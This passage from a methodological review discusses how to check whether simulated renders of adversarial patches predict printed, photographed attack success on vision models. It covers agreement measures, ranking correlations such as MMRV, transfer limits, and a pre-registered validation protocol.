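The consistency is the highest image-by-image agreement that the two rates allow. The frontal group at 1 to 3 metres has a consistency of 96.97%, but its true agreement could be anywhere from 24.45% to 96.97%. It would be about 53% if successes in the renders were unrelated to those in the photographs. In the close, steep group, nearly every attack failed in both tests, so the agreement must be 99.81%. Yuan and Zhang had the pairs needed to calculate agreement for every group but report only the rates.

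Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, compared a detector's results on photographs and rendered images for a different task, detecting rocks in lunar-like terrain. They matched each rock in a photograph with its copy in a rendered image and measured how well the detector's best box overlapped the true one in each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the average absolute difference between the two overlaps. If the overlaps are 0.9 and 0.1 for two photographed rocks but 0.1 and 0.9 for their copies, the average overlap is 0.5 in both sets, but the score is 0.8 because the overlaps differ by 0.8 for each rock.

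This measure can still miss a disagreement, because the detector's boxes in the real and simulated images might both overlap the true box by 0.6 but be shifted to opposite sides of it. *Reconstructing Objects in-the-wild for Realistic Sensor Simulation* (2023) avoids this by measuring the overlap between the two predicted boxes. For a hiding attack, comparing the detector's confidence in the two images would also help, because a small change near the threshold can turn a success into a failure.

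### Checking the ranking

Checking whether simulated and printed tests rank attacks in the same order requires testing several attacks both ways. Robotics researchers have a similar problem when they use a simulator to choose between navigation models. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a room with cardboard obstacles and built a copy of it in the simulator Habitat. They ran nine navigation models in the room and in the copy, with the same starting points and goals. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

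They then calculated the correlation between the nine models' simulated and real scores. For success rates, it was only 0.18, partly because the simulated rates barely differed, with nearly every model succeeding almost every time. For a score that also penalises detours, the correlation was 0.603, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

The main fault Kadian and colleagues found was in how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real one stopped. Some models had learned to use the sliding as a shortcut. The researchers turned sliding off and tried different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. With the best setting, which had no sliding and no random error, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the score that penalises detours, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell to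 5.

The new figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine models and the same real runs on which they report the result. They could have set aside a few models, or one arrangement of obstacles, to test the chosen settings. Turning off sliding is easy to justify because the real robot doesn't slide, but leaving out random error is harder to justify because the robot's movements do vary. Kadian and colleagues take the better result without random error as a sign that their model of the variation was wrong.

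Counting wrongly ordered pairs treats a trivial mistake and a serious one alike. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) proposes the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each mistake by its real consequences. With $n$ models and real scores $r_i$, it is

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,|r_i-r_j|\,v_{ij},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulation puts models $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Calculated from the averages that Kadian and colleagues publish, it fell from about 0.11 to 0.04. The changes therefore removed the most serious mistakes. With sliding on, for example, a model that used only a colour camera scored 0.69 and one that used a depth sensor scored 0.64, but in the real room they scored 0.44 and 0.59. With sliding off, the simulator put them in the right order.

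The best model in the room was also the best in the simulator before any of these changes, so someone who wanted only the best model would have chosen correctly despite the weak correlation. The attack that works best digitally is not guaranteed to work best when printed. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks were the most effective on digital ballots, but Kamal and colleagues still had to print and scan all six attacks to find out which worked best on paper.

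Ranking measures are unstable when only a few attacks are compared. *H2RBench* (2026), a robot benchmark with four methods per task, therefore calculates its correlations over all 16 combinations of method and task. This gives more data, but it can make a simulation look better at ranking than it is. Suppose attacks A and B succeed in print 80% and 70% of the time at close range, and 20% and 10% at long range. A simulation gives 70% and 80% at close range, and 10% and 20% at long range. The simulation puts the attacks in the wrong order at both distances, but the correlation over all four points is 0.95 because the simulation correctly shows that both attacks work better at close range. A tester choosing an attack should compare the order within each condition.

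Whether a simulation ranks attacks correctly also depends on the score used. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, compares three control programs in simulation and on a real arm. Overall, both tests ranked the programs in the same order in all four settings. But the rates of safety violations in the two tests had a correlation of only 0.09, and the simulation ranked the programs correctly by violation rate in two of six cases. A patch simulation that ranks attacks correctly by average precision could similarly rank them wrongly by the share of people they hide.

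### Why a good result may not carry over

After the check against photographs, Yuan and Zhang used AdvScene on 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, with 2,457 rendered views of each. They added two classifiers and two detectors, as well as attacks meant to cause any wrong label or to hide an object. The check had covered only attacks on one vision transformer, each meant to produce a chosen label, so the results for the other models and aims were not compared with printed tests.

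The researchers say they rely mainly on near and medium distances, where AdvScene agreed best with the photographs. This limit is hard to apply to the new scenes because they give distances there as multiples of the anchor view's distance, not in metres. AdvScene exaggerated the attacks' success at distances over 3 metres, and a car's camera is usually farther than that from a roadside sign.

The victim model can change the result even if the images stay the same. Chen and Negrut compared photographs with renders made using a standard formula for how surfaces reflect light. For the same pairs of images, the average difference was 0.23 with a detector trained on photographs and 0.38 with one trained on the renders. How realistic a simulation is therefore depends on which features the model has learned to use. For example, a classifier that relies on broad shapes might give the same answer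 for a render and a photograph, while one that relies on fine texture might not.

A different printer could also make the photographs and renders agree less closely, since one with duller colours would change the photographs but not the renders. AdvScene matches its patch to the digital file, and Yuan and Zhang list printing defects and surface reflectance among what they leave out. The close agreement under 3 metres suggests that printing did little to weaken these patches, or that it weakened them about as much as errors in the renders did.

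AdvScene is also limited in what it can show about printable colours. Yuan and Zhang optimised patches with four different weights on the non-printability score, from zero upwards, and found that success hardly changed. They conclude that the score doesn't widen the range of views in which a patch works. But the score is meant to help a patch survive printing, and this test rendered the patches without printing them, so any unprintable colours were kept.

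A simulation may also be inaccurate for new attacks, for a similar reason. If it leaves out sensor noise, it may be accurate for patches with large, bold shapes but greatly overestimate how well patches with fine detail work. The seven patches that Yuan and Zhang printed came from one method, with the same limits on colour and smoothness, so their textures were probably similar.

The evidence that a simulation matches reality can be weaker for one task than for a closely related one. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated robot arms with real ones and reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, using 752 real tasks. The correlations for opening and closing things are also positive, but they have fewer real trials and wider error bars.

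When no photographs exist for a new setting, researchers sometimes compare only the general appearance of simulated and real images. *Who Is Ego?* (2026), which tries to identify who is wearing a camera from another camera's footage, compares the scores of 24 methods on simulated and real data for people and vehicles. For several kinds of animal and for drones seen from the ground, no real data exist for the task, so it compares only how the images look. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) gives some support for doing this with ordinary driving scenes, because it finds that a detector's results on real and rendered images agree more closely when standard image-quality scores are better. The support is weaker for adversarial patches, which can depend on details that barely affect such scores. On the ballots, how accurately the printer copied the noise did not predict which attacks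 worked.

### Carrying out the check

In a sound check, the tester fixes the patch, its size and position, the victim model, the rule for success and the range of camera positions before anyone takes a photograph. The tester also decides in advance how to group the positions and how large a gap between the simulated and photographed results would be acceptable. Otherwise, it would be too easy for the tester to pick out the distances at which the simulation did well and call those the reliable ones.

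At each position, the camera should take at least three photographs: the bare object, the object with an ordinary pattern the same size as the patch, and the object with the patch. The simulation then renders all three. If the vision model fails on the bare object in the render but not in the photograph, the 3D copy of the scene is at fault, not the patch. Shrestha and colleagues took the two photographs in each of their pairs seconds apart so that both had the same light and exposure.

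An error in the camera's estimated position can look like a fault in the simulation, so it needs a check of its own. Shrestha and colleagues planned to find the position from a printed reference frame, but someone had reassembled the frame incorrectly. In the photographs, its width was 0.55 times its height, when the two should have been equal. They instead worked out the distance from the length of the toy vehicle,

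$$d=\frac{fL}{L_{\text{px}}},$$

where $L$ is the vehicle's real length, $L_{\text{px}}$ its length in the image, and $f$ the camera's focal length in pixels. This is a cheap second measurement even when the reference frame is intact. It gives only the distance, so the tester still needs another way to find the angle.

The tester then runs the same model and the same resizing software on every image. The most useful results for each condition and scene are four counts: the number of pairs in which the attack worked in both images, in neither, only in the photograph, and only in the render. Readers can use these counts to calculate the success rates, the signed gap and the image-by-image agreement. If the attack never worked in the photographs for a condition, the results also need an upper bound on its success rate there, because a small number of failures is compatible with a fairly high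 success rate.

The uncertainty should reflect the number of scenes as well as the number of photographs. Shrestha and colleagues calculate intervals by repeatedly drawing a random set of vehicles, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result each time. They had only three test vehicles, so one draw in nine consisted of the same vehicle three times, which made the intervals wide. Yuan and Zhang give no intervals in their table but could calculate them the same way from their seven scenes.

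Matched pairs can also correct a biased simulation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this for robots with a method called prediction-powered inference. For a patch, the tester would simulate $N$ camera positions and choose $n$ of them at random for photographs. If $f_j$ is 1 when the attack works in the render from position $j$, and $y_i$ is 1 when it works in photograph $i$, the estimated printed success rate is

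$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-f_i).$$

The first term of the estimate is the simulated success rate, and the second corrects it using pairs of renders and photographs taken from the same position. Suppose a patch works in 60% of 2,000 renders. In 100 randomly chosen pairs, it works in 58 renders and 40 photographs, a difference of 18 percentage points. The estimated success rate in photographs is then 60% − 18% = 42%.

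The renders help more when each one gives the same outcome as its matching photograph more often. If the outcomes differ in 18 of the 100 pairs, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 5 from the photographs alone. If they differ in 50 pairs, the standard error is about 7 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the renders. The totals, and therefore the consistency, are the same in both cases. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, so the estimate would be less certain if the photographs all showed a single object.

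Finally, the tester repeats the check with an attack, a printer and a victim model that were not used to build or adjust the simulation. It helps to change them one at a time before changing them together. If the agreement disappears only with the new printer, the simulation needs a better model of printing. If it disappears only with the new victim model, that model is probably affected by some difference between renders and photographs that did not affect the original model. After the simulation is adjusted to fix either problem, it must be checked against new photographs, because the ones that revealed the problem are no longer an independent test.
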